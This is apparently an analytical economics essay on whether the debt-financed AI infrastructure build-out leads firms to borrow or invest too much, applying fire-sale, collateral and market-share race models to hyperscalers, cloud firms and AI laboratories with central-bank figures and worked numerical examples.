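Drechsel and Kim also estimate what happens if a regulator is wrong about what firms borrow against. They work out the best taxes for an economy where firms borrow against assets, then impose them on one where firms borrow against earnings. The table shows the effect on welfare, expressed as a permanent change in consumption.

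| | Labour supply fixed | Labour supply flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Right policy | +0.60% | +0.60% |
| Wrong policy | −1.95% | −0.52% |
| Difference | 2.55 points | 1.12 points |
| Difference when taxes address only effects through the borrowing limit | 0.01 points | 0.53 points |

Drechsel and Kim kept the 2.55 figure in the version they published in 2024, but it is a poor measure of the harm from discouraging debt when firms already borrow too little. It comes from the case with a fixed labour supply, where extra debt doesn't affect borrowing limits through wages and almost all of the loss comes from distributive effects. The wrong policy in that case also subsidised investment by about 29 per cent, so it changed much more than the amount of debt. The 0.53 points in the flexible case are a better measure of the loss from taxing debt that should have been encouraged.

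For an industry, the deciding fact is whether its loan contracts limit debt by earnings or by the value of assets.

### Today's price or tomorrow's

Even when lenders base loans on asset prices, the result may depend on which date's price they use. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 today and will be worth at least $18,000 in a year, and lenders will lend up to 60 per cent of its value. A lender who uses today's price will lend up to $18,000. One who uses the lowest likely price when the loan falls due will lend up to $10,800. If today's price then drops by 20 per cent but the outlook for next year stays the same, the first limit falls to $14,400 and the second stays at $10,800.

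Ottonello, Perez and Varraso (2022) show in *Are Collateral-Constraint Models Ready for Macroprudential Policy Design?* that this difference can remove the case for limiting debt. They start from Bianchi's model, where lenders value a country's income at current prices. In that model, a tax on debt before a crisis helps keep those prices up during the crisis.

Now suppose lenders care only about the value of income in the next period, when the loan falls due. To raise that value, households would have to borrow less now so that they are richer in the next period. But the purpose of a looser limit was to let them borrow more now. The planner therefore cannot improve on the market, and the outcome is constrained efficient, meaning that households borrow neither too much nor too little. Ottonello and colleagues prove a similar result for loans secured on capital in fixed supply.

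Their result assumes that a government cannot make binding promises about its future policy. A government that could make them would still not tax debt before a crisis. Once a crisis had begun, it would promise to subsidise borrowing during the recovery. The subsidy would raise spending and prices in the recovery, and the prospect of those higher prices would loosen the limit during the crisis.

The result also leaves out distributive externalities, because the model's borrowers are all alike. When Lanteri and Rampini let firms differ, they find that the price of used capital is too high, whichever date's price lenders use to value collateral.

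It is hard to tell from economic data whether lenders base borrowing limits on current or future prices. Ottonello and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to Argentina, and both produced crises in a little over 5 per cent of years, with falls in consumption and output like those in the data. The version with future prices needed an extra shock, such as a sudden cut in the share of income that lenders accept as collateral, because it has no downward spiral of its own. Loan applications do not settle the question either, because a bank that asks about current income may only be using it to predict future income.

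The two limits rest on different assumptions about when a borrower could cheat. If borrowers can default only when repayment is due, lenders care about what they could seize then. If borrowers could commit fraud as soon as they receive the money, lenders care about what they could seize when they make the loan.

Ottonello and colleagues estimate that failing to tax debt when lenders use current prices costs 0.13 per cent of consumption on average, while taxing debt when lenders use future prices costs only 0.015 per cent. A regulator who thought the two cases equally likely would therefore do better to impose the tax. A mistaken tax does much less harm here than in Drechsel and Kim's exercise, partly because households here would have borrowed the right amount without the tax, whereas Drechsel and Kim's firms already borrow too little.

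One needs to know whether a fall in an industry's asset prices today, with no change in the outlook, reduces how much its firms can borrow.

### Household borrowers and self-fulfilling crises

Drechsel and Kim report that two other models of borrowing countries also produce too little borrowing. In a 2013 model by Gianluca Benigno and co-authors, the borrowers are households that earn wages, and higher wage income loosens their borrowing limit. Each household ignores how its choices affect what others earn and can therefore borrow. If extra debt before a crisis would raise other households' wage income during it, households borrow too little. Higher wages tighten the borrowing limit of a firm that has to pay them, so whether this channel applies to an industry depends on whether its borrowers receive wages or pay them.

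In Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model, households borrow too little because they fear a panic. A crisis can start just because people expect one. If everyone expects collateral to lose value, they expect tighter credit and cut their spending, which lowers the value of collateral and proves them right. To protect themselves, households save more and end up with less debt than a planner would choose. No household can prevent a panic alone, but a government that could rule one out would remove the need for some of those savings.

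This result holds only if the same economic conditions can support both a high and a low asset price. If only bad news about their real prospects can cause a crash, borrowers have no reason to save for a panic of this kind.

### Too much investment in booms, too little in busts

Investment can also be too high at one time and too low at another. He and Kondor (2016), in *Inefficient Investment Waves*, find this in a model where firms hold cash and capital but have no debt. Capital sometimes produces cash and sometimes needs cash for maintenance, and good or bad luck affects all firms at the same time. A firm can build a unit of capital at a fixed cost or dismantle one and recover slightly less.

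Eventually each firm discovers a new project. Half find one that uses their existing kind of capital, and the other half find one that needs cash. The two groups then trade, and the price of capital equals the amount of cash in the economy per unit of capital.

In He and Kondor's numerical example, a unit of capital in the right hands finally produces 4.2 and a unit of cash produces 2. Capital is therefore worth 2.1 units of cash to society once the projects arrive. But its market price depends on how much cash there is:

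| | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|
| Cash per unit of capital when firms start to build or dismantle | 3.14 (build) | 1.13 (dismantle) |
| Price of capital if the projects arrive then | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| Worth of capital to society at that point, in units of cash | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cash per unit of capital at which the planner would do the same | 4.03 | 0 |

In a boom, a firm builds capital partly because it may be able to sell it at a high price. The planner ignores that gain because it is the buyer's loss, and would wait to build until firms had more cash. In a bust, a firm wants cash partly because it may be able to buy capital cheaply, so it dismantles capital that the planner would keep until firms ran out of cash.

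He and Kondor prove that firms always dismantle capital too early in a bust. Firms invest too much in a boom only under some conditions, though letting them borrow against their capital makes this more likely. Both errors would disappear if firms could insure one another in advance against finding the wrong kind of project, or could raise money against their projects' future output.

Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. If a government puts a floor under the price of capital in a bust, firms dismantle less of it, but they also expect a better price and so build even more in the next boom. He and Kondor show that a floor set too high can reduce welfare in both booms and busts, while a well-chosen one can raise it in both. Simply limiting investment in booms can also do harm, because firms may then hoard too much cash.

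So we need to establish whether firms have to trade equipment after they learn who has the best use for it, without having been able to agree on terms beforehand.

### The deciding facts

The table lists the fact behind each result and what it would mean for AI firms. Several of these facts could hold at once, and the errors could then partly offset each other.

| Fact about the industry | Direction of the error | What one would have to observe among AI firms |
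|---|---|---|
| Buyers of used equipment are shorter of cash than sellers | Too little new investment | Who buys older chips, and whether they have less cash and credit than the sellers, both in normal times and in a downturn |
| Lenders limit debt to a multiple of earnings | Too little borrowing, as far as the limit is concerned | Loan terms that refer to earnings rather than the value of chips, and wages that fall when borrowers become poorer |
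| Lenders limit interest payments relative to earnings | Either way | Loan terms on interest payments, and whether wages or interest rates respond more |
| Only future asset prices affect borrowing limits | None before a crisis | Credit that stays the same when chip prices fall temporarily |
| Borrowers live on wages | Can be too little borrowing | Debts that depend on households' wages rather than companies' revenue |
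| Fear alone can start a crisis | Too little borrowing | Firms that hold large cash reserves because lenders might all withdraw at once, even without bad news |
| Firms trade equipment after learning who can use it best, and cannot agree terms in advance | Too little investment in busts, and often too much in booms | Whether contracts for computing capacity can depend on whose models succeed |

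## Does the financing of the AI build-out meet the models' conditions?

In late 2026, specialised cloud firms and AI laboratories fit the credit-boom models fairly well, because they depend on outside money and a slump in demand for AI would hit them all at once. The hyperscalers fit less well, because they earn a lot of cash, most have strong credit ratings, and they are large enough to notice their own effect on prices. The loan contracts also affect the fit, because many rest on a customer's promise to pay rather than on the current price of chips.

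### How much the industry owes

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) examined the financing of data centres in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 per cent of bond issues by investment-grade non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023.

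Larger sums do not appear as debt. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started. They also have more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount.

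The European Central Bank (ECB) put off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It added Anthropic to the Fed's seven companies and used a different method, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, puts hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at only about $65 billion because it counts the money raised in particular deals rather than everything the companies have promised to pay.

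Estimates of banks' exposure also differ. The Fed's figure of close to $1 trillion covers the largest US banks' exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electric utilities. The Chicago Fed, one of the Fed's regional banks, looked at business loans to AI software and infrastructure companies in late 2025. It found that large banks had committed about $450 billion, of which borrowers had drawn $150 billion.

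| Amount | What it measures | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026 | Fed |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Publicly traded debt for advanced computing still outstanding | Fed |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven companies | Fed |
| Over $3 trillion | The same companies' future leases, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Fed |
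| Over $4 trillion | Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies | ECB |
| Close to $1 trillion | Largest US banks' exposure, broadly defined | Fed |
| $450 billion | Large banks' business-loan commitments to AI companies, late 2025 | Chicago Fed |

The sources differ slightly on when the seven companies pass $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) has them passing it by the middle of the year, while Fed Governor Michael Barr said in November that they would pass it before the year's end.

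Adding these figures together would count the same data centre several times. For example, a hyperscaler might sign a 15-year lease, at $1 billion a year, on a developer's unfinished data centre. The developer borrows $8 billion against the lease, including $2 billion from a private credit fund that has borrowed $1 billion from a bank. The hyperscaler has now committed $15 billion, the developer owes $8 billion, the fund owes $1 billion and the bank is exposed to $1 billion, but all these sums depend on the same rent.

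The $15 billion also overstates what the hyperscaler owes in today's money. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, 15 yearly payments of $1 billion are worth $9.7 billion now. The Fed did not discount its totals, and it warns against comparing them directly with debt. A company pays nothing on a guarantee unless the asset loses enough value, so $3 trillion is close to the most the seven companies could have to pay, not what they expect to pay.

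Still, much of this borrowing would be the hyperscalers' problem in a bust. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes how a common arrangement works:

1. A group of investors, often including a private credit firm, sets up a separate company to buy or build a data centre.
2. The investors put in some of the money, and the new company borrows the rest privately.
3. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract to buy computing capacity.
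4. It may also give guarantees, which make lenders more willing to lend.

Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture of this kind. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the venture, and the debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. US accounting rules do not require a company to record a lease until the asset comes into use. The ECB expects that if AI earnings disappoint, these obligations will move gradually onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets, which would worsen their credit ratings.

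### Who would run short of cash?

In the models, firms sell equipment because they have run out of cash and cannot borrow more. Few hyperscalers were near that point in 2026. The Dutch bank ING (2026) judged that the large technology companies could pay for most of their AI investment out of growing cash flow, and that Alphabet and Amazon could borrow more without losing their credit ratings. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion.

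A hyperscaler can also cut its investment before it has to sell assets. Suppose one earns $150 billion a year from its operations, spends $110 billion on new data centres and pays $20 billion in rent and interest. If its earnings fall by 30 per cent, to $105 billion, it can halve that spending to $55 billion and still have $30 billion left after rent and interest. A specialised cloud firm has less room to cut. If it has revenue of $10 billion, running costs of $3 billion and loan payments of $6 billion, it has $1 billion to spare. A 20 per cent fall in revenue leaves it $1 billion short, even if it stops building.

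The Fed's account of chip finance also suggests that laboratories and specialised cloud firms have trouble borrowing on their own. As EconoTimes reports, makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main kind of AI chip, guarantee the chips' resale value so that such firms can buy them on credit. Data-centre developers rely on leases with stronger companies to raise money for construction. If these firms could borrow freely against future profits, they wouldn't need this help.

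The firms building AI would probably run short of cash at the same time, because most of them earn their money from AI. Weak demand for AI services would hurt laboratories, the cloud firms that serve them and the developers that house the chips. Hyperscalers also have income from advertising, software or retail, but their guarantees and leases leave them with part of the smaller firms' losses. The Fed therefore considers these large companies more exposed than they appear from their balance sheets.

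Hyperscalers' cash flow limited their need for debt until this year, but borrowing has recently become more important even for the strongest firms. The Fed compares the building of data centres to the telecom boom of the 1990s. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, adds that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecom cycle.

### Do lenders rely on chips, contracts or earnings?

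A chip-backed loan normally has two kinds of security, the chips and the customer's contract to use them. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. The steps below use invented numbers to show how such a loan can work.

1. The cloud firm sets up a subsidiary and gives it a customer contract. The customer promises to pay $100 million a year for four years.
2. The subsidiary buys 10,000 chips for $300 million. A lender provides $210 million at 10 per cent interest, and the cloud firm puts in $90 million.
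3. Each year, $25 million of the customer's payment covers electricity and other running costs. The lender receives about $66 million, and the cloud firm keeps about $9 million.
4. After four years the subsidiary has paid off the loan and owns the chips outright. The cloud firm has got back only $35 million of its $90 million, so it needs the chips to be worth at least $5,500 each just to break even.

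If the customer stops paying after two years, the subsidiary still owes $115 million. The lender can take the chips, but to recover its money it must sell them for $11,500 each, or 38 per cent of their original price. A lender therefore cares about the resale price mainly when the contract fails.

This weakens the collateral externality, because a temporary drop in chip prices has no effect as long as the customer pays. A firm that needs a new loan after the drop may be able to borrow less, but even then the lender mainly considers what the chips would sell for if the customer defaulted later. A residual value guarantee also refers to a future price. This reliance on future prices brings the loans closer to the case in which Ottonello and colleagues found no reason to limit debt before a crisis, though their result leaves out losses from forced sales between firms.

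Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are not secured by chips. Investors judge whether the whole company will earn enough to repay, and rating agencies compare its debt with its earnings or cash flow. These earnings-based limits on borrowing resemble the ones in Drechsel and Kim's model, where firms borrow too little because they ignore that extra debt lowers wages and so raises earnings.

But wages are a small part of the cost of running a data centre, and the rent for computing time matters far more. More capacity lowers this rent, and with it the earnings of every other firm that rents out chips. Suppose a cloud firm earns $40 million on sales of $100 million and can borrow three times its earnings. If rents fall by 5 per cent, its earnings drop to $35 million and its borrowing limit falls from $120 million to $105 million. Each firm that installs more chips ignores this effect on its competitors'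 credit. So limits based on earnings could lead cloud firms to build too much, whereas in Drechsel and Kim's model they lead to too little borrowing.

The laboratories that rent the chips gain when rents fall, and if their credit depends on earnings, they can also borrow more. Whether the industry as a whole builds too much for this reason depends on who needs the extra credit most. Laboratories with large losses may have no earnings to borrow against, in which case lower rents help them mostly by saving cash.

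### How a circular deal works

Circular financing means that a supplier funds or part-owns a customer that commits to buy from it. A simplified deal might go as follows:

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a laboratory.
2. The laboratory uses the money to rent computing time from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company spends $6 billion of this on 200,000 of the chipmaker's chips.
4. The chips cost $2 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $6 billion in sales and a gross profit of $4 billion.

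The chipmaker has paid out $12 billion in all and received $6 billion back. It also owns shares, which may end up worth much more than $10 billion or nothing. An outsider who saw only the sales would overestimate how much demand exists without the chipmaker's money. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand "hard to gauge".

The shares can also affect reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and the ECB notes that both companies record changes in the value of those stakes as "other income". Nvidia has stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic.

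Suppose the chipmaker has also guaranteed that each of the 200,000 chips will be worth at least $12,000 in two years. If the laboratory fails and the price drops to $8,000, the chipmaker owes $800 million on the guarantee. It also loses its $10 billion of shares and the laboratory's future orders. Firms that looked independent would all lose money from the same event, as the models require.

Circular deals can also make a fire sale less likely. A laboratory that sells shares has no fixed repayment to make, unlike one that borrows. A chipmaker's guarantee works as insurance, because in a bust a rich firm pays lenders who would otherwise have to sell chips to recover their money. In Lorenzoni's model, the problem arises because nobody can provide such insurance. So circular financing reduces the risk of a fire sale if the chipmaker can pay when the guarantee falls due, but increases it if the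 chipmaker is in trouble at that point.

Ownership ties are also relevant to a problem in He and Kondor's model, where firms must trade capital after learning who can make the best use of it. An ordinary take-or-pay contract binds a laboratory to pay even if its rival builds the better model and needs the computing time more. An investor with stakes in both laboratories is partly insured against this outcome, because its gains on the winner offset some of its losses on the other. Nvidia has this partial insurance because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its stakes alone do not insure the laboratories.

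If misleading sales figures lead investors to overestimate demand, they may put too much money into AI even without a pecuniary externality. Evidence that investors are too optimistic therefore doesn't show that the credit-boom models apply.

### What would used chips fetch in a bust?

A forced sale does more damage the further the price falls. A chip's price depends on the rent it can still earn. Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run, which leaves $1.50. If the rent halves to $1.00, only $0.50 is left, so the chip's earnings fall by two-thirds and its resale value falls by roughly as much. A chip still has some value as long as its rent exceeds its running cost, even if newer chips are far better.

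Old chips can hold their value while computing capacity is scarce. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told CNBC in November 2025 that all of the firm's A100 chips, which date from 2020, were in use. He also said that when one contract for newer H100 chips ended, another customer took them at 95 per cent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in presenting its chips as durable, but the claim fits ING's judgement in July 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply. Neither statement shows what the chips would sell for if demand fell.

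Companies have guessed differently about how long the equipment will last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta lengthened it to five and a half for most of its servers. These assumptions greatly affect reported values. If a firm spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip evenly over six years, it records a value of $15,000 after three years, compared with $7,500 if it spreads the cost over four. The ECB sees a parallel with 2008 in loans that last longer than the assets they financed.

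Two studies of other industries give a sense of how large discounts on specialised equipment can be. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, followed the sale of equipment from aerospace plants in southern California that closed after the Cold War, when military orders had shrunk. On average, the equipment sold for about 28 per cent of its original cost, adjusted for inflation and normal wear. More specialised equipment sold at larger discounts, and other aerospace firms bought a disproportionate share of the equipment.

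Pulvino (1998), in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, studied sales of used narrow-body aircraft between 1978 and 1991, comparing each price with an estimate of what an aircraft of that model and age would normally sell for at the time. Airlines with little room to borrow sold at an average of about 14 per cent below that estimate. They were also more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, especially in a downturn. Financially healthy airlines bought more aircraft when prices were low.

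Pulvino compared airlines that were short of cash with others selling similar aircraft in the same market, so the 14 per cent discount is much closer to the effect of a forced sale than Ramey and Shapiro's 72 per cent. It leaves out any fall in price that affects all sellers equally. The 72 per cent includes that fall, but also includes the permanent loss of value when military demand shrank, which a planner could not have prevented by making aerospace firms borrow less.

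Both can serve as rough tests of the chip-backed loan described above. After two years, a $30,000 chip with an assumed life of six years is recorded at $20,000, and the lender needs $11,500.

| | Resale price per chip | Lender's result per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | $20,000 | Full repayment |
| 14% discount, as for aircraft | $17,200 | Full repayment |
| 72% discount, as for aerospace equipment | $5,600 | Loss of $5,900 |

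With the larger discount, the lender loses about half of the remaining $115 million. Chips are less specialised than much aerospace equipment, since many companies can use them for many tasks. But a used aircraft can fly for decades, while a chip has to compete with much better ones within a few years.

Hyperscalers would be the natural buyers in a bust because they would probably still have cash and could use the chips. They might buy as Pulvino's healthy airlines did and stop prices from falling very far. But they would have to want more capacity during a slump in AI, have enough power and space for the chips, and be willing to run older hardware. If they were cutting back too, the chips would go to users with less to gain from them, such as universities or firms that run simple models.

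In ordinary years the second-hand market may work differently. Young companies often rent older chips because they cannot afford the newest ones, so lower rents help firms that are short of cash. Cheap used machines do the same in Lanteri and Rampini's model, which finds too little investment in new equipment. But the cloud firms that lose the rent may be deeply in debt and could need the money more, so the direction of the effect is uncertain even outside a bust.

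### Are the firms small enough to ignore their effect on prices?

The basic models assume that each borrower is too small to affect the price of the assets it may have to sell, which is a poor description of hyperscalers. The earlier fire-sale example can show how much the assumption matters. In that example, firms owe 0.75 altogether and sell one unit of capital at a price of 0.75. An extra unit of debt lowers the price by 0.5 and costs society 0.50.

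Now suppose that N equal firms share the debt, and each one takes account of how its own borrowing affects the price. One of them sells 1/N units, so the lower price costs it 0.5/N in lost revenue, in addition to the unit of debt it must repay. It therefore has to sell

(1 + 0.5/N) / 0.75

more units, each worth 1 to it. Subtracting the debt of 1 that it pays off gives its net cost:

| Number of equal firms | Cost to the borrowing firm | Cost to society | Wedge |
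|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

In this example, the wedge disappears with four firms. Each firm ignores the harm to the other three, but it also counts the money buyers save when the price falls as a cost, and these two errors cancel out. With two firms, each would be more cautious about debt than a planner would want. The number of firms at which the errors cancel would change with the amount of debt and how quickly buyers lose interest.

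AI has a few hyperscalers and a larger group of smaller cloud firms and developers. If the smaller firms sold most of the chips, and none of them had a large share of the sales, the wedge would be close to the one in the standard model. If two or three large firms sold most of them, the standard model would overstate the problem. Competition for customers gives large firms another reason to build, separate from the fire-sale problem. ING notes that debt lets them expand capacity faster and so gain market share.

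### Reasons for calm and for concern

ECB President Christine Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro-area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on similar corporate bonds. The hyperscalers had to pay more to borrow, in both dollars and euros. Such an increase is expected when a few companies issue a lot of debt, and it gives them some reason to slow down. Lagarde also expected a broader range of firms to start borrowing for AI, and those firms may be weaker than the ones investors have financed so far.

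The Fed described the overall debt of US businesses and households as moderate and the banking system as sound and resilient. The close to $1 trillion of bank exposure includes credit to large technology companies that could probably repay even in a severe slump, so it is less alarming than it looks. The ECB likewise judged that a fall in AI-related asset prices would not hurt euro-area banks much directly, but could hurt them through their links with other financial firms.

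Those other firms hold many of the riskier claims. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller companies) have bought the weaker debt from data-centre projects. According to 樊, business development companies had recently fallen in price, investors were withdrawing more money than they were putting in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits make a fund less likely to have to sell its loans at once. But a fund losing money to withdrawals has less to lend to a cloud firm that needs to replace a loan falling due.

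Long leases and long-term bonds make it harder for fear alone to start a crisis, since lenders cannot all demand their money back at once. The risk is greater for firms that need new money every year to keep building or to cover losses. If these firms kept large cash reserves to guard against such a crisis, they might borrow and invest less than a planner would choose, as in Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model. Barr warned that the complexity of AI finance could worsen a sell-off, because investors would not know who was bearing the losses.

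The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 of its market contacts in September and October, and 87 per cent named AI among the main risks to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring. The sample is small, and the respondents were thinking of high share prices and cyberattacks as well as debt. The survey is weak evidence on whether firms borrow more than a constrained planner would want.

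### A verdict on each condition

The case that firms are borrowing too much is strongest for specialised cloud firms and developers that owe fixed payments and depend on a few AI customers. It is weak for hyperscalers now, but would strengthen if they kept replacing cash flow with debt. The table applies the eight conditions to each group, with the constrained planner as the benchmark.

| Condition | Hyperscalers | Specialised cloud firms, developers and laboratories |
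|---|---|---|
| More borrowing leaves less cash in a bust | Met: leases and take-or-pay contracts add fixed payments to debt | Met where they borrow or sign such contracts; not where they sell shares |
| Firms cannot borrow freely in a bust | Mostly not met | Probably met, since many already need guarantees or others' leases |
| Many firms run short together | Partly met, through guarantees and shared customers | Probably met, since most depend on demand for AI |
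| Prices fall when borrowers become poorer | Uncertain: they may be buyers rather than sellers | Plausible, but hyperscalers with cash could limit the fall |
| Each firm ignores its own effect on prices | Mostly not met | Largely met for the smaller firms |
| The price fall does harm through forced sales or tighter credit | Weak, since their credit depends mainly on earnings | Forced sales are the likelier channel; contracts and guarantees weaken the effect on credit |
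| Firms have a real choice about how much to borrow | Met: they could pay for much of their investment from cash flow | Partly met: some may already borrow as much as lenders allow |
| Someone can restrain borrowing and compensate losers | Uncertain, because much of the obligation is off the balance sheet | Uncertain, because much of the lending comes from outside banks |

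## Why can a race for market share make firms overinvest?

The hyperscalers fit the credit-boom models poorly, but they could still overinvest in a race for customers. When a firm spends to win a larger share of a market, it causes its rivals a loss, called the contest externality. This externality requires only rivals and a prize for them to divide, not borrowing limits, so it would exist even if every firm paid for its data centres out of savings.

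Having only a few large firms was a safeguard in the fire-sale example, but it isn't one here, because two large firms are enough for a race. Each may foresee exactly how its spending will affect everyone and still go ahead, since part of the reason for spending is to take revenue from rivals.

### Business stealing and patent races

N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) studies firms that each pay a fixed cost to enter a market. Suppose a new cloud company would cost $10 billion to set up and would earn $12 billion from its customers after other expenses. If $9 billion of that would otherwise have gone to existing companies, the newcomer makes a profit of $2 billion, but the industry has spent $10 billion to earn $3 billion more. Mankiw and Whinston call this business stealing, and show that it tends to produce too many firms when they all sell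 the same product. If the products differ, customers also gain from more choice, and there can be too few firms.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) applies a similar idea to patent races, in which only the first inventor wins. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and a laboratory that spends $35 million has a 60 per cent chance of making it. A second laboratory with the same cost and chance of success would raise the probability that somebody succeeds from 60 to 84 per cent. That increase is worth $24 million, less than the $35 million the second laboratory spends. But that laboratory can expect to win $42 million, because it wins whenever it alone succeeds and half the time when both do. The extra $18 million comes out of the first laboratory's expected winnings.

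In Loury's model, the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete, but each firm spends more on research than is best for society. The overspending result assumes that the winner collects the full value of the discovery. If other people benefit too, a race may bring research spending closer to the best level for society.

### A market shared in proportion to spending

A simple example shows how large the excess can be. N firms invest a total of X, and together they earn revenue of

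A·Xᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1, so each further dollar of investment adds less revenue than the one before. Each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of the investment. A firm that invests x therefore makes a profit of

A·x·Xᵃ⁻¹ − x

It takes its rivals' spending as given and invests until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar of revenue:

A·Xᵃ⁻¹ − (1 − a)·A·x·Xᵃ⁻² = 1

The first term is the average revenue per dollar invested. The second is the firm's own loss from the fall in that average when it invests more. If the firms are identical, each invests X/N, and the condition becomes

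A·Xᵃ⁻¹·(N − 1 + a)/N = 1

If the firms chose X together, they would stop when one more dollar added only one dollar to the revenue of the whole industry:

a·A·Xᵃ⁻¹ = 1

Solving both conditions for X and dividing the first answer by the second gives

X in the race / X for joint profit = [(N − 1 + a)/(N·a)]^(1/(1 − a))

With five firms and a = 0.5, the ratio is 1.8², or 3.24, so the firms invest more than three times the amount that would maximise their joint profit. The table shows the amounts when A = 20.

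| $ billion | Firms choose together | Firms race |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | 100 | 324 |
| Total revenue | 200 | 360 |
| Joint profit | 100 | 36 |
| Investment per firm | 20 | 64.8 |
| Profit per firm | 20 | 7.2 |

All five firms would prefer the outcome in the first column, but none would keep to it without an enforceable agreement. When total investment is $100 billion, one more dollar earns the firm that spends it $1.80, of which $1.00 is new revenue for the industry and 80 cents comes from the firm's four rivals. At $324 billion, another dollar earns the firm $1.00 but adds only 56 cents to the industry's revenue. The wedge between the firm's return and the industry's joint return is then 44 cents per dollar.

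A single firm would have no rivals to take revenue from, so its ratio would be 1. With a still at 0.5, the ratio is 2.25 for two firms and 3.61 for ten, and it approaches 4 as the number of firms grows.

### What if outsiders gain too?

Joint profit leaves out everyone except the firms. Suppose customers and other outsiders receive benefits worth 80 per cent of the industry's revenue, on top of what the firms earn. The best total investment now satisfies

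1.8·a·A·Xᵃ⁻¹ = 1

which gives $324 billion, exactly what the racing firms invest. Compared with the joint-profit level, the race costs the firms $64 billion in profit, but outsiders' gains rise by $128 billion, from $160 billion to $288 billion. The firms still take business from one another, yet society has no reason to want them to invest less.

| Outsiders' gain, as a share of revenue | Investment in the race, relative to the best level for everyone |
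|---|---|
| 0% | 3.24 |
| 20% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.44 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.81 |

In general, the excess investment disappears when outsiders gain a fraction (N − 1)(1 − a)/(N·a) of revenue. If they gain more, even racing firms invest too little.

The same equations also describe ordinary competition. Suppose each dollar buys one unit of identical computing capacity, so that A·Xᵃ⁻¹ is the price at which firms rent it out. Most customers would have paid more than this price, and when a is 0.5 their savings equal 100 per cent of revenue, more than the 80 per cent needed. The five firms should therefore build $400 billion of capacity, rather than the $324 billion they choose. A firm that expands reduces its rivals' revenue by lowering the price, so customers gain what the rivals lose. Under this reading, the firms build too little however many of them there are.

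A race for market share wastes resources only if the spending moves customers between firms without benefiting them enough to justify it. Two laboratories might each spend an extra $1 billion to release their next model a week before the other. If their efforts cancel out, customers get nearly the same models at nearly the same time, and most of the $2 billion is wasted. But if the money makes both models much better or cheaper, customers may gain far more than $2 billion.

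Other firms may also learn from a company's research without paying for it, a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), separated these spillovers from business stealing in data on US companies between 1981 and 2001. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales to measure how directly the firms competed. Companies gained when firms with similar technology did more research and lost market value when competitors did more research, but the gains were larger. The economists estimated the return to society from additional research at about 55 per cent and the return to the company doing it at about 21 per cent.

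If AI research has similar spillovers, laboratories may do too little of it even in a fierce race. Engineers who change jobs take ideas with them, and rivals can copy a published training method. But a rival cannot use another firm's data centre for free, and much of the money goes into equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Some of that equipment is needed for research, so it contributes to spillovers indirectly. The case for more research is still stronger than the case for more chips to serve customers another firm could have served equally well.

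### A BIS model of the AI race

Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper published in July 2026, combines a contest with the fire-sale problem. It assumes that most of the revenue from AI will go to a few dominant positions, and that firms invest to win one of them.

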